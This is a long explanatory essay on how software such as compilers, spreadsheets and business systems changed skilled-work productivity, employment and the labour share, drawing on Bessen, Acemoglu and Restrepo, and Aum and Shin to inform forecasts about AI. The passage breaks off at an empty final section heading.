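# How complex software changed the productivity of skilled work, and what that record says about AI

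## What complex software does to a job, and how the effect is measured

Complex software carries out a whole body of skilled or clerical procedures. Examples include compilers, database systems, spreadsheets, design programs and business systems. Since the 1950s it has taken over work that firms once paid trained people to do by hand, and for most of that time economists have argued about its effects on output, employment and pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument, because many forecasts about AI and office work draw on what happened with earlier software. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

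### The main kinds of software

- Compilers translate instructions that a person can read, such as an algebraic formula, into the codes that a machine executes. IBM shipped its FORTRAN compiler in April 1957, according to the Software Preservation Group's *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II*. The leader of the project, Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalled wanting to spare programmers much of the bookkeeping and repetitive planning of coding by hand.
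- Relational databases store information in linked tables, so that a user can ask for data without knowing where the machine keeps it. Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, proposed the idea in 1970, and commercial products followed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Before that, as IBM's *The relational database* recounts, specialists often had to write a whole program to fetch one piece of information.
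- Spreadsheets recalculate a page of figures whenever one of them changes. VisiCalc went on sale on 17 October 1979, the date in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. Small businesses had mostly done such sums by hand on ledger sheets, as its co-creator Dan Bricklin remembered in the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of computing’s future* (2012). VisiCalc had forerunners: Strategic Finance's *The VisiCalc Dawn* mentions working spreadsheets on mainframe computers in the 1960s.
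- Computer-aided design programs took over much of the labour of drawing and redrawing plans. Universities and manufacturers experimented with them from the 1950s. AutoCAD, released in 1982, ran on personal computers and put them within reach of small firms, as the Computer History Museum's *Computer-Aided Design* describes.
- Business systems, which the trade calls enterprise resource planning, took over the posting of accounts, the checking of invoices and the tracking of stock. The German company SAP had built programs for all of these by 1975, and its R/3 system of 1992 made it a global supplier. The name dates from 1990, and the defining feature is a set of modules, one for each department, that share a single database, as IEEE's *Enterprise resource planning* explains.

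Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, calculated that software and information-processing equipment rose from about 8 per cent of American private investment outside housing in 1950 to more than 30 per cent in 2012.

All five kinds of program work in the same way. A programmer has to understand every step of a procedure and write the steps down, and the computer then repeats them. A computer that runs a payroll goes through nearly the same steps as the clerks who used to do it. Economists call a task *routine* if someone can write it down as explicit rules. Mopping a floor is dull but not routine in this sense, because it takes a kind of sight and adjustment that nobody knew how to turn into rules. Calculating a compound interest table is routine, even though it once took schooling. *Nonroutine analytic tasks* are the analysis, design, planning and research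 that resist explicit rules.

### Tasks, jobs, occupations and industries

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An occupation includes all jobs with roughly similar bundles, at any employer, and an industry includes all firms that sell a similar product, whatever occupations they employ. Accounting is an occupation, and accountants work in almost every industry.

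Software changes individual tasks, but most people want to know how it affects jobs, occupations and the economy. An invented example shows how much these effects can differ. Suppose a planning analyst in 1978 produces one departmental budget in a 40-hour week, and the firm then buys a spreadsheet program that makes the arithmetic ten times as fast.

| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with a spreadsheet |
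|---|---|---|
| Calculating and recalculating the figures | 20 | 2 |
| Choosing the assumptions | 12 | 12 |
| Explaining the result to managers | 8 | 8 |
| Total for one budget | 40 | 22 |

When a spreadsheet cuts the arithmetic in a 40-hour budget from 20 hours to 2, the analyst's productivity rises tenfold for that task but by only about 82 per cent for the whole job, which now takes 22 hours. The other 20 hours are the *remaining work*. Because the spreadsheet doesn't shorten them, even instant arithmetic could only double the analyst's output.

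The analyst also may not produce 82 per cent more budgets. Managers who once accepted a single forecast may ask for the same budget under five sets of assumptions. The 18 hours then go into a better budget, which a count of budgets doesn't measure. Or the analyst may take on a new duty. Autor thinks employers usually give unfamiliar tasks to people first, because people can improvise, and hand them to machines once someone has worked out the rules.

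The analyst might be one of 20 in a company of 1,000 people. With the spreadsheet, 11 analysts can produce the budgets if the company still wants 20 a week, but it needs all 20 analysts if it wants 36. The number of analysts it needs therefore depends on how many budgets it can use. Even if nine analysts leave, the company cuts its total hours by only 0.9 per cent, and it has to weigh that saving against the price of the computers and the weeks spent learning to use them. The percentage saving would be smaller still across an industry in which only some firms have bought the program.

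### Terms for the effects

*Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. The official American measure, set out in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, divides real output (output adjusted for price changes) by hours. These hours include coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid holidays. Labour productivity can rise for many reasons besides software, such as better management, larger scale and more equipment per worker, so the Bureau also publishes *total factor productivity*, which compares output with all measured inputs combined, including capital. A firm that buys expensive machinery can raise its labour productivity without raising its total factor productivity.

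Software *substitutes* for workers if cheaper software lowers the demand for them, and *complements* them if it raises that demand. The same software can do both. In Autor's example, airport computers issue boarding passes and assign seats in place of gate agents, but also help the agents find another flight for a stranded passenger. Whether airlines want more or fewer agents depends on which effect is larger and on how many more people fly.

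That last influence depends on *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the 20 analysts work for a consultancy that sells budgets and passes the whole saving on to its clients, an elasticity of one means that clients buy enough extra budgets to keep all 20 at work, leaving aside the cost of the computers. Some lose their jobs if the elasticity is lower, and the consultancy hires more if it is higher.

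The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. When it is above one, the share of spending that goes to the input that became cheaper rises. If that input is computing and the other is labour, the *labour share*, the part of national or firm income paid to workers, falls. Software can also affect some workers differently from others. *Skilled labour* is work that needs long training or a degree, and the *skill premium* is the pay gap between workers with a college degree and those with a high-school education. A program that replaces clerks and helps managers tends to widen that gap.

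### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence comes from single sites, where someone times a piece of work, or adds up its cost, with and without the program. These measurements tie the effect closely to the program, and for the 1950s and 1960s there is often little other evidence. But they usually cover one task at a workplace that was keen to try the new tool, and the people reporting them often had a stake in it. Backus, for instance, used salaries, staff numbers and rental charges at computing centres to estimate that programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer in 1954. The estimate is plausible, but he had used the same arithmetic to argue for his own project at IBM. Even an honest site measurement cannot show whether a computing centre later employed more programmers or fewer.

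Occupation counts show how the mix of jobs has changed, at least for the country as a whole. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census records going back to 1880, matched the occupation codes across decades, and calculated each group's share of all jobs. They found that since 1990, office jobs such as secretary and billing clerk have fallen by more than half as a share of employment, while managers and business analysts have multiplied. They caution that titles can mislead, because some of today's managers do what a supervisor used to do. Much else changed over the same century, including the number of women in paid work, the length of schooling and the level of immigration, so a decline in some occupation after computers arrived is weak evidence that computers caused it.

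A worse problem is that a count treats each occupation as fixed. The analyst in the example is still an analyst in the census after half the old job has disappeared. German surveys asked workers directly what they did, and Autor reports that most of the change in tasks between 1979 and 1999 happened within detailed occupations rather than through movement between them. American researchers have often relied on official job descriptions, which the Department of Labor rarely revised. Studies that attach one fixed description to each occupation will probably understate how much work has changed.

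Job advertisements help show how the tasks in a job change, because employers rewrite the advertisements all the time. Researchers count how often words for particular tasks appear in each thousand words of advertising, which lets them follow a single job title through the decades. But an advertisement describes the person an employer hopes to hire, which may have little to do with what the existing staff do. Advertisements also leave out jobs that firms fill by word of mouth or promotion, and fashions in their wording change. Surveys of workers can mislead too. When Autor and a colleague included a question about short, repetitive tasks in a 2008 survey, cleaners, guards and food workers reported about as many as clerks did. They had answered truthfully, but repetitive work is not necessarily work that a programmer could reduce to rules.

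Firm and national accounts compare total output with total inputs, so they cover what the other sources leave out. Comparisons between firms are subject to selection bias, because well-run companies tend to buy new software early and would probably have outperformed the others anyway. National figures have problems with coverage and prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes government and non-profit bodies serving households from its business productivity figures, because statisticians estimate their output mainly from staff pay. The figures therefore don't include the gain when a tax office halves its paperwork.

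Prices are harder to measure. To know how much software a country has produced, statisticians have to separate a rise in spending from a rise in price, and the product keeps improving. *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement* (Fleming, 2024) describes the American procedure. When a publisher brings out a much-changed version of a program, the Bureau asks it to estimate what the new features cost to develop, and divides that sum by the number of licences sold of the old version. If the features cost $2 million and the old version sold 20,000 copies, the improvement counts as $100 a copy, and the index records no change when the price goes up from $1,000 to $1,100. The調 calculation ignores what the features are worth to the buyer, so a cheap alteration that saves every user an hour a day would count for almost nothing. Software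 that firms write for themselves has no selling price, and the official figures draw on programmers' wages, with an adjustment for productivity.

Fleming's own estimate starts from the cost of everything that companies' software departments use and allows for gains in their productivity. On that basis software prices fell by 6.4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2021, against a published fall of 2.0 per cent. This is a large error for software and a small one for the economy: correcting it raises GDP growth by 0.1 percentage points. Mispriced software could thus hide some of the gains from computing, but in those years not a boom. (The correction does not reach the better budgets and designs that people make with the software, which may matter more.)

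The record is thinner for earlier decades because the United States began to count business software as investment in its national accounts only in 1999. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) point out that the consumer price index for software is still not explicitly adjusted for quality, and that new ways of charging make prices harder to compare. These problems matter more for AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites an OECD price indicator, adjusted for differences between models, that fell by about 80 per cent between March 2023 and January 2025. If that is anywhere near right, spending on AI is a very poor guide to how much of it people use.

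### Four views of the record

Evidence of this quality has allowed people to draw different conclusions from the same seventy years. The *expansion view* is that software makes skilled output cheaper and so creates more skilled work than it removes. The *replacement view* is that software substitutes for labour, including skilled labour, and shifts income to the owners of capital. The *slow-gains view* is that remaining work and the pace of organisational change limit and delay what software achieves, which would explain why computers took so long to show up in productivity statistics. The *break view* is that AI can take over the remaining work too, so the past pattern may not hold. Supporters of the break view can cite Deming and colleagues, who note that earlier software followed instructions written in advance, whereas AI systems infer rules from data, including rules that nobody has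 managed to write down.

The views overlap, and someone could consistently accept slow gains for the 1980s and a break for the 2020s. The expansion and replacement views disagree about whether demand for skilled output grew fast enough to make up for the hours saved, and about which workers gained when software took over particular tasks. Whether the slow-gains view is right depends on how much of a saving on one task remains in the finished project, and on how many years pass before it shows up in a firm's accounts or a country's. The break view differs from the other three on whether the work that programmers could never reduce to rules will still need people.

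## The case that software creates more skilled work than it removes

Supporters of the expansion view accept that software reduces the hours each piece of work takes, but they expect customers to buy so much more at the lower price that the trade needs more people than before. In *Automation and Jobs* (2017, final version 2019), James Bessen worked out when this happens and tested his answer on two centuries of American manufacturing.

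### The condition for more jobs

Bessen starts with an industry whose output equals the number of workers multiplied by what each one produces. He assumes that competition keeps the price of a unit equal to its labour cost, and that wages stay the same. His argument then has four steps.

1. Software multiplies each worker's output by *a*.
2. The labour cost of a unit falls to 1/*a* of its old level, and competition brings the price down with it.
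3. Customers buy more. If the demand elasticity is a constant *e*, they buy *a*ᵉ times as much.
4. Each worker now makes *a* times as much, so the industry needs *a*ᵉ ÷ *a* = *a*ᵉ⁻¹ times as many workers.

Employment therefore rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. Suppose productivity rises by half, so that *a* = 1.5:

| Demand elasticity | Price | Output | Employment |
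|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −33% | +125% | +50% |
| 1 | −33% | +50% | no change |
| 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |

If each of the 20 budget analysts in the earlier example produced 82 per cent more, their consultancy would need about 36 analysts at a demand elasticity of 2 and about 15 at an elasticity of 0.5.

The elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls, and the gain in productivity determines by how much. In a market with an elasticity of 2, doubling productivity doubles employment and tripling it triples employment. Bessen uses this to argue against the common belief that AI will destroy jobs because it improves so quickly.

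When demand has a low elasticity, customers spend less on a product after its price falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers who pay a third less per unit buy 22 per cent more, so their total bill falls by 18 per cent. They can spend the savings elsewhere, and other industries may hire. Autor (2018), working with Anna Salomons, found a pattern like this in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. Total employment grew in all of them, while employment in the industries with the fastest productivity growth fell relative to the rest. Growing populations would have raised total employment anyway, but the finding is still some reassurance about the number of jobs. It is less reassuring for a draughtsman whose old employer no longer needs drawings done by hand and who has no training for the jobs that are opening up.

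### Better products and new tasks

Software can also raise demand without lowering the price. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, stresses better quality and new products as well as lower prices when explaining why the number of American developers has kept growing. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the industry would keep all its workers if product improvements led customers to buy 22 per cent more at the new price. So an industry can add jobs even where customers care little about price. Including these other sources of demand makes the expansion view more realistic but also harder to refute, because its supporters can credit almost any growth in sales to quality after the fact.

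Brookings' *How AI-powered software development may affect labor markets* points out that new products bring new tasks: personal computers, the web, mobile phones and cloud computing each gave developers new kinds of program to write. One of its authors worked for GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool. The paper also cites an estimate that 74 per cent of people in professional occupations in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. That estimate reflects changes in professional work from all causes, so it doesn't show how much software contributed.

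Software also moves work from one occupation to another. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes how a graphic designer used to draw a page, send it to typesetters, mark corrections on the typeset version and send it back. The desktop publishing programs of the 1980s let designers set and revise pages themselves. Typesetting jobs declined and design jobs grew.

Bessen looked for the same pattern across American occupations from 1980 onwards. He estimated that employment in an occupation with average computer use grew by about 1.7 per cent a year more than it would have without computers. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers heavily, and subtracting this effect reduced the gain to 0.45 per cent a year. Well-paid jobs increased and low-paid ones decreased. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude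 in *Technology and Labor Markets* that technology in the twentieth century consistently raised demand for occupations that required more education and paid more. Both studies are better evidence that technology favours skilled work than that it increases total work.

### Cotton, steel and cars

For his historical test, Bessen compared the yards of cloth, tons of steel and number of vehicles Americans bought per head with the amount each worker produced per hour. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. The mills therefore hired more people, including more weavers, even though machines eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth.

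The number of production workers in American cotton and synthetic cloth mills then fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Over the same years, the number in the steel industry fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Productivity had grown fairly steadily throughout, at the average rates below, but the elasticity of demand had fallen sharply. Bessen describes his elasticity estimates as very rough.

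| Industry | Productivity growth per year | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that customers ran out of valuable uses for the product. In *Automation and jobs*, a short summary of the research, he writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set and then a third. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts increased sales only a little.

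Bessen models this mathematically by ranking all the possible uses of a product by their value to the customer, who buys for every use worth more than the price. In the simplest case he covers, the elasticity of demand is proportional to the price. Suppose the units make the two equal and the price starts at 4. Each time productivity doubles, the price halves, falling to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and employment goes from 20 per cent of its peak to 74, 100, 82 and 53 per cent. Jobs grow until the elasticity falls to one, then shrink. Bessen proves that several other common distributions of value produce the same rise and fall, and he fitted one of them, the lognormal, to his three industries.

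The fitted curves account for at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per head. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any smooth curve will fit two series that move steadily for a century, and three large, successful industries are a small sample. But other researchers have found the same rise and fall in manufacturing employment in many countries. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of the steel jobs, to productivity growth that demand failed to match, so imports don't explain most of the decline. The share falls to 35 per cent for textile jobs lost after 1995, because by then foreign competition had ruined the American clothing makers who bought the cloth.

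So the history supports the expansion view for a certain stage in an industry's life. Automation and employment grew together in cotton for a century, but a forecast that extended the trend from 1900 would have been badly wrong by 2000. The workers in Bessen's series were mill hands and steelworkers, so applying the lesson to accountants or engineers requires a guess about how much more accounting and design work people would buy at a lower price.

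Bessen tested whether computers followed the same rule. If a long history of automation had left demand for factory goods close to its limit, computers should have reduced employment in manufacturing and raised it elsewhere. He compared job growth in 227 industries between 1984 and 2007 with government survey data on whether people used a computer at work. Average computer use was associated with about 1 per cent a year of extra job growth outside manufacturing and a loss of about 3 per cent a year within it. When he controlled for each industry's average growth rate, the gap between the sectors remained, but computer use was associated with job losses in both. As a further check, he predicted computer use from how sedentary an industry's jobs had been before computers spread, and again found a link to job growth outside manufacturing. The contrast between the two sectors looks fairly solid,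 but whether computers appear to have added jobs outside manufacturing depends on the method.

### Savings that do not reach the price

The condition assumes that customers get the whole saving. Bessen checked this for cotton and steel. If prices fall in proportion to labour costs, productivity should move in step with the wage divided by the price. The correlation was 0.98 for cotton and 0.88 for steel, which departed from the pattern mainly after 1974, when steelmakers' energy and materials became more expensive. Many mills sold much the same cloth and rails, so none could keep its prices up for long.

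In *Shocking Technology*, Bessen and Righi (2019) used online résumés to identify firms that had suddenly hired many software developers, a sign of a large investment in custom programs. Afterwards, productivity rose by about 5 per cent, revenue by 11 per cent and employment by 7 per cent on average. These results support the view that software expands employment. But labour's share of revenue fell and operating profits rose, as one would expect if firms kept part of the saving because rivals couldn't copy the program. In mature industries, employment grew little or fell. Elsewhere, firms may have taken some of their growth from competitors, in which case the industry as a whole gained fewer jobs than these firms did.

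If customers get only part of the saving, demand must be more elastic for employment to rise. Suppose the price falls to 1/*a*ˢ of its old level, where *s* is 1 if customers get the full saving and 0 if they get none. Employment then changes by a factor of *a*ˢᵉ⁻¹, so it rises only if the elasticity is greater than 1/*s*. With *s* at one half and productivity up by 50 per cent, the price falls by 18 per cent instead of 33. Customers with an elasticity of 2 buy 50 per cent more, which the existing staff can produce, so the 50 per cent gain in jobs from the first table disappears. This can happen even if firms keep none of the saving, because wages may be only part of a product's cost and saving labour leaves the rest unchanged.

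### How long demand can keep growing

Bessen's tests rejected a constant elasticity in all three industries, so *a*ᵉ⁻¹ predicts employment reasonably well after a modest gain in productivity but poorly after a huge one. In the market where elasticity equals price, if both start at 2 and productivity rises tenfold, the constant-elasticity formula gives ten times as many jobs. Employment actually falls by about 40 per cent, because the price drops past the point at which customers have most of what they want. Fast progress can therefore create jobs quickly and then use up the demand that supported them.

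Bessen (2019) forecast in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that elasticities would change little over the next ten or twenty years where AI served the same markets as earlier software, but added that rapid cost cuts could eventually saturate those markets too. Much of the recent discussion uses the name *Jevons paradox*, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Fortune (2026), reporting one economist's use of the idea to predict more employment from AI, asked whether clients have a large unmet need for legal memos, financial models and consultants' presentations. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes the optimistic case for software, where lower costs would make many small applications worth building, but leaves open whether demand will grow proportionally more than costs fall. The answer depends on what customers would do with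 more of the product, which nobody can learn by studying the technology.

### Work that still needs people

If a machine can make a product with no labour, making it employs no one, however much customers buy. The weavers kept their jobs because the last 2 per cent of the work still needed them. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Others, such as boarding-house keeper and telegraph operator, disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service. This is good evidence that complete automation used to be rare. It is much weaker evidence of job security, since an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as having survived.

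Partial automation can also reduce employment even when the elasticity of demand exceeds Bessen's threshold of one. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) compares the elasticity of demand with the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Cheaper machines lower the price of the product, which increases sales, but they also encourage firms to replace workers with machines. Workers gain only if the first effect is larger. With a demand elasticity of 2 and an elasticity of substitution of 3, for example, cheaper machines reduce employment. Bessen's threshold suits tools that multiply what each worker can do, but demand has to respond more strongly where firms can easily replace workers with machines.

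Demand for workers also depends on how much of their job the machine takes over. Liu and colleagues contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over most of an operator's work and sharply reduced demand for operators, with a program that files an academic economist's expense reports. The economist can spend the time saved on research, and demand for economists may even rise. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* applies similar reasoning to more than 900 American occupations, rating each on how many of its tasks AI can do, how much it needs a human, and how strongly demand responds to price. Bessen argued in 2026 that software developers are still needed to design new products and to verify that the programs match the design. He accepted that their employment could fall if producing software no longer required any human labour.

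## The case that software replaces labour, skilled labour included

Bessen's weavers kept their jobs because each new loom made them faster at weaving. But once a program calculates pay, a firm has no use for a payroll clerk who is quick at doing it by hand. Supporters of the replacement view think the clerk's experience is typical of software and increasingly common among professionals.

### Moving tasks from people to machines

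The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model of this process. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some of which go to labour and others to capital, meaning machines and programs. Technology then affects workers in three ways:

- Capital takes over tasks that people used to do, so a smaller share of income goes to wages. This is the *displacement effect*.
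- Production gets cheaper, which raises demand for everything that goes into it, including the tasks people still do. This is the *productivity effect*.
- New tasks appear that people do better than machines, which raises the labour share again. This is the *reinstatement effect*.

When software displaces workers from a task, average pay falls unless productivity rises enough to offset the drop in labour's share of income. Suppose production takes 100 tasks, firms spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them, so wages make up 60 per cent of income. If software takes over one of those 60 tasks, the labour share falls to 59 per cent. Average pay equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so output per worker has to rise by 1.7 per cent to keep pay where it was.

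Whether it rises that much depends on how much cheaper the software is than the worker. If the software does the task at 1/*c* of the old cost, output goes up by a factor of about *c* to the power 0.01, because the task accounts for a hundredth of spending. With the number of workers and the stock of equipment fixed, the results are roughly these:

| Saving from using software for the task | Output | Average pay |
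|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1% | −1.6% |
| 50% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| 81% | +1.7% | no change |
| 90% | +2.3% | +0.6% |

A firm gains by switching to software that is 10 per cent cheaper than a person, but workers as a group gain only if it is more than about 81 per cent cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies below that threshold "so-so". Acemoglu's examples, in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, are self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus, which save firms a little money while the customer does some of the work. So a mediocre program can be worse for workers than a very capable one, contrary to the usual fear.

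The example assumes that displaced workers find work on the other 59 tasks. If they don't, some of the loss comes as unemployment instead of lower pay. The example also leaves out later investment in equipment, which raises output per worker and can help pay recover. If a newly invented task done by people replaces one done by machines, the labour share returns to 60 per cent and workers keep their part of the extra output.

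Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American industries and attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred the movement of tasks from industry accounts, so they may have counted other causes of a falling labour share as displacement. Their figures cover robots and other machinery as well as software. Restrepo's later survey of the field found "wide qualitative support" for displacement effects, which supports their direction but leaves their size open.

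### Korean firms and their software

Economists need to separate software from other capital to find out whether it replaces labour, and few countries' records allow this. South Korea's do, because its accounting rules make firms list the software they buy as a separate asset. Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, used data on Korean firms and workplaces to estimate the elasticities of substitution between labour and equipment and between labour and software.

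Economists disagree about how easily capital replaces labour. Those who study whole economies tend to explain the falling labour share with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, since cheaper capital then takes a growing share of spending. But most studies of individual firms and plants have found an elasticity below one. Both could be right if capital includes two types that differ in how easily they replace labour.

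The method relies on wages varying across Korea while a licence for a design program costs about the same everywhere. Suppose two factories use only labour and software, and one is in a town where wages are 10 per cent higher. If the elasticity is one, both spend the same amount on software for each unit of wages. If it is 1.6, the factory in the higher-wage town spends about 6 per cent more on software for each unit of wages, because it has replaced some of its labour with software.

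Advanced factories could also raise local wages, which would confuse cause and effect. To address this in an earlier draft from 2022, Aum and Shin first removed the part of local wage differences that came from education, experience and demographics. They then used only the differences they could predict from the growth of local service industries, which compete with factories for the same workers. The final version uses wage differences "across regions or industries", according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Software as a cause for decline of labour's share of income* (2024).

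Aum and Shin estimated an elasticity of about 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software. When the price of an input halves, spending on it relative to wages changes by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity minus one:

| | Equipment (0.6) | Software (1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity relative to labour after the price halves | +52% | +203% |
| Spending relative to wages after the price halves | −24% | +52% |
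| Spending relative to wages after five halvings | a quarter of the old level | eight times the old level |

A firm that spent 5 on software for every 100 it paid in wages would therefore spend about 7.6 after one halving and 40 after five. Its spending on equipment would fall relative to wages even though it bought more equipment.

Software can be a substitute for labour in Aum and Shin's sense, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, without reducing employment. The 2022 draft puts the demand elasticity facing a typical manufacturer at about 3.6, well above the elasticity of substitution. By Carpena and Galle's condition, a firm whose software gets cheaper should therefore hire more people, some of them to serve customers it has won from rivals.

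The main result is that software accounts for two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018, or 2.9 of 4.4 percentage points in the passage the blog post quotes. Roughly half of this came from firms replacing labour with software, and the rest from higher *markups*, the gap between a product's price and its cost. Firms that used a lot of software became more productive and kept part of the saving as profit. They also took market share from other firms, which lowered the national labour share further because they already had high markups and low labour shares. Cheaper equipment made little difference because its effect on spending raised the labour share while its effect on markups lowered it.

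Company accounts from 2000 to 2018 fit this explanation. In the 2022 draft, when a firm's software assets were higher by 1 per cent of its value added, its labour share fell by about 1.1 percentage points more over the following year. Its sales also grew by about 1.5 per cent more. Equipment had no clear link with the labour share. These are correlations, and expanding firms may simply buy more software.

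The evidence that software differs from equipment is fairly good, but the two-thirds figure is much less certain. Every method in the draft gave a higher elasticity for software than for equipment, and the preferred estimate for software, 1.7, was clearly above one. But the estimate was 1.12 in a simple regression, 1.16 with a different arrangement of the production formula, and 1.47 without the many plants that reported no software. None of these three is precise enough to rule out an elasticity of one. The estimates also came from manufacturing plants in 2015 alone, and Aum and Shin applied them to the whole economy over about three decades.

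The result also depends on how fast software became cheaper. Korea's official price index misses much of the improvement in software quality, so Aum and Shin corrected it in their May 2022 draft with an adjustment that American statisticians use. In that draft, software explained 51 or 77 per cent of the decline, depending on how the calculation treated markups. In their slides from that September, the figure was 61 per cent.

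### Software aimed at professionals

A fall in the aggregate labour share could come entirely from clerks and machine operators, but the September slides give weak evidence that skilled workers lost share too. The slides split each Korean firm's wage bill between production workers and everyone else, and software was more strongly linked to the falling share of the non-production staff. But that group includes both managers and filing clerks, so it is a poor measure of skill.

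In *Why Is the Labor Share Declining?*, Aum and Shin (2020) point out that the US labour share had drifted down since about 1970 and began to fall faster in 2000, just as investment in software was rising rapidly. They found that software had affected service industries more than manufacturing, and high-skill cognitive occupations more than routine jobs in the middle of the pay range. This is the opposite of the usual account, in which computers hurt clerks and help professionals. They described their evidence as suggestive, which seems right, because two trends that turn at about the same time may be unrelated, and globalisation was also changing American employment at the time.

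Baksy (2024), in *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand*, offers a reason why software would begin to do professionals' work at that point. Between 1980 and 2000 the American skill premium rose by almost 20 percentage points, which made accountants, lawyers and financial analysts expensive. Firms then had more to gain from programs that did part of that work. Baksy's examples include software that searches documents for evidence in lawsuits, tax and invoicing programs, and tools that automate much of the design of computer chips.

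In Baksy's model, a firm can pay a fixed sum for a technology that lets capital do a larger share of its skilled tasks. Professionals lose the tasks that the software takes over. But skilled work as a whole also gets cheaper, so firms use more of it in place of unskilled work, which raises demand for the remaining skilled tasks. With the values Baksy chose to match the American economy, the loss of tasks is the larger effect, and the skill premium grows more slowly. It did so after 2000, rising by only 6 points in 19 years. If firms had been unable to adopt such technologies, the 2019 skill premium in the model would have been 8 percentage points higher and the labour share almost 10 points higher.

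The model tracks both series even though Baksy didn't tune it to fit either. This shows only that the explanation could work, since other models might fit as well. For a more direct test, Baksy measured the share of workplaces in each American local labour market that had adopted accounting software, and found that accountants' wages grew more slowly where adoption was higher. A comparison of patent texts with job descriptions also showed that new inventions had become more closely related to the tasks of skilled workers.

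Slower wage growth is a weaker effect than replacement. Baksy's evidence suggests that accounting software weakened accountants' position relative to other workers, but firms may have adopted it first in places where the profession was changing for other reasons. Demand for skilled workers as a whole kept growing throughout the period, but more slowly.

### Other explanations for the labour share

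Software is one of several proposed explanations for the falling labour share. Some economists blame market power. If firms face less competition, they can raise prices above costs, and profits take a larger share of income even if machines replace no workers.

Baksy argues against the markup explanation on the grounds that higher markups should reduce skilled and unskilled workers' shares of income about equally, whereas slower growth in the skilled share explains almost 70 per cent of the recent fall in the American labour share. The argument is weaker if firms pay professionals partly in stock options, because rising profits then affect the two groups differently. Aum and Shin count higher markups among the effects of software, so rising markups don't by themselves rule out software as a cause.

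A related explanation is the growth of "superstar" firms, which sell a lot with few employees. As they gain customers from other companies, the national labour share can fall even if no firm's own labour share changes. An OECD working paper, *Labour share developments over the past two decades*, found this shift in countries where the share had fallen. The labour share also fell among the most productive firms, mainly because new firms with low labour shares joined the group. The paper attributes the process so far mainly to technological dynamism rather than anti-competitive behaviour. This is compatible with Aum and Shin's account, in which software helps such firms grow, but it doesn't separate the effect of software from that of other technology.

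Accounting rules may explain some of the decline too. Suppose a firm pays 60 in wages and has value added of 100 after subtracting 5 for software. If statisticians reclassify the software as investment, they no longer subtract the 5, so value added becomes 105 and the labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent, although nobody's pay or job has changed. When statisticians revise every year's figures this way, the decline gets steeper as spending on software grows. Aum and Shin's 2022 draft cites research by Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, who found that the labour share declines only if value added includes such intangible investment. The title of *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline* states the opposite conclusion. If Koh and colleagues are right, software is still central to the decline, but partly because of how statisticians record it.

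*What drives labor share change?* (Song, 2021) found that the labour share moved in different directions in different Korean industries. In electronics and other capital-intensive industries, where firms can easily substitute capital for labour, the share tended to fall as capital per worker rose, and these industries were growing fast. A country that specialises in chips and screens could therefore see its national labour share fall for reasons that have little to do with office software.

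A single elasticity can also hide a lot of variation. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) objects that such estimates treat substitution as a fixed property of the technology. The same program may replace workers in one company and assist them in another, depending on how managers divide the work. The average elasticity of 1.6 across Korean plants could include many plants where software complemented the staff.

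### What a smaller share means for pay and jobs

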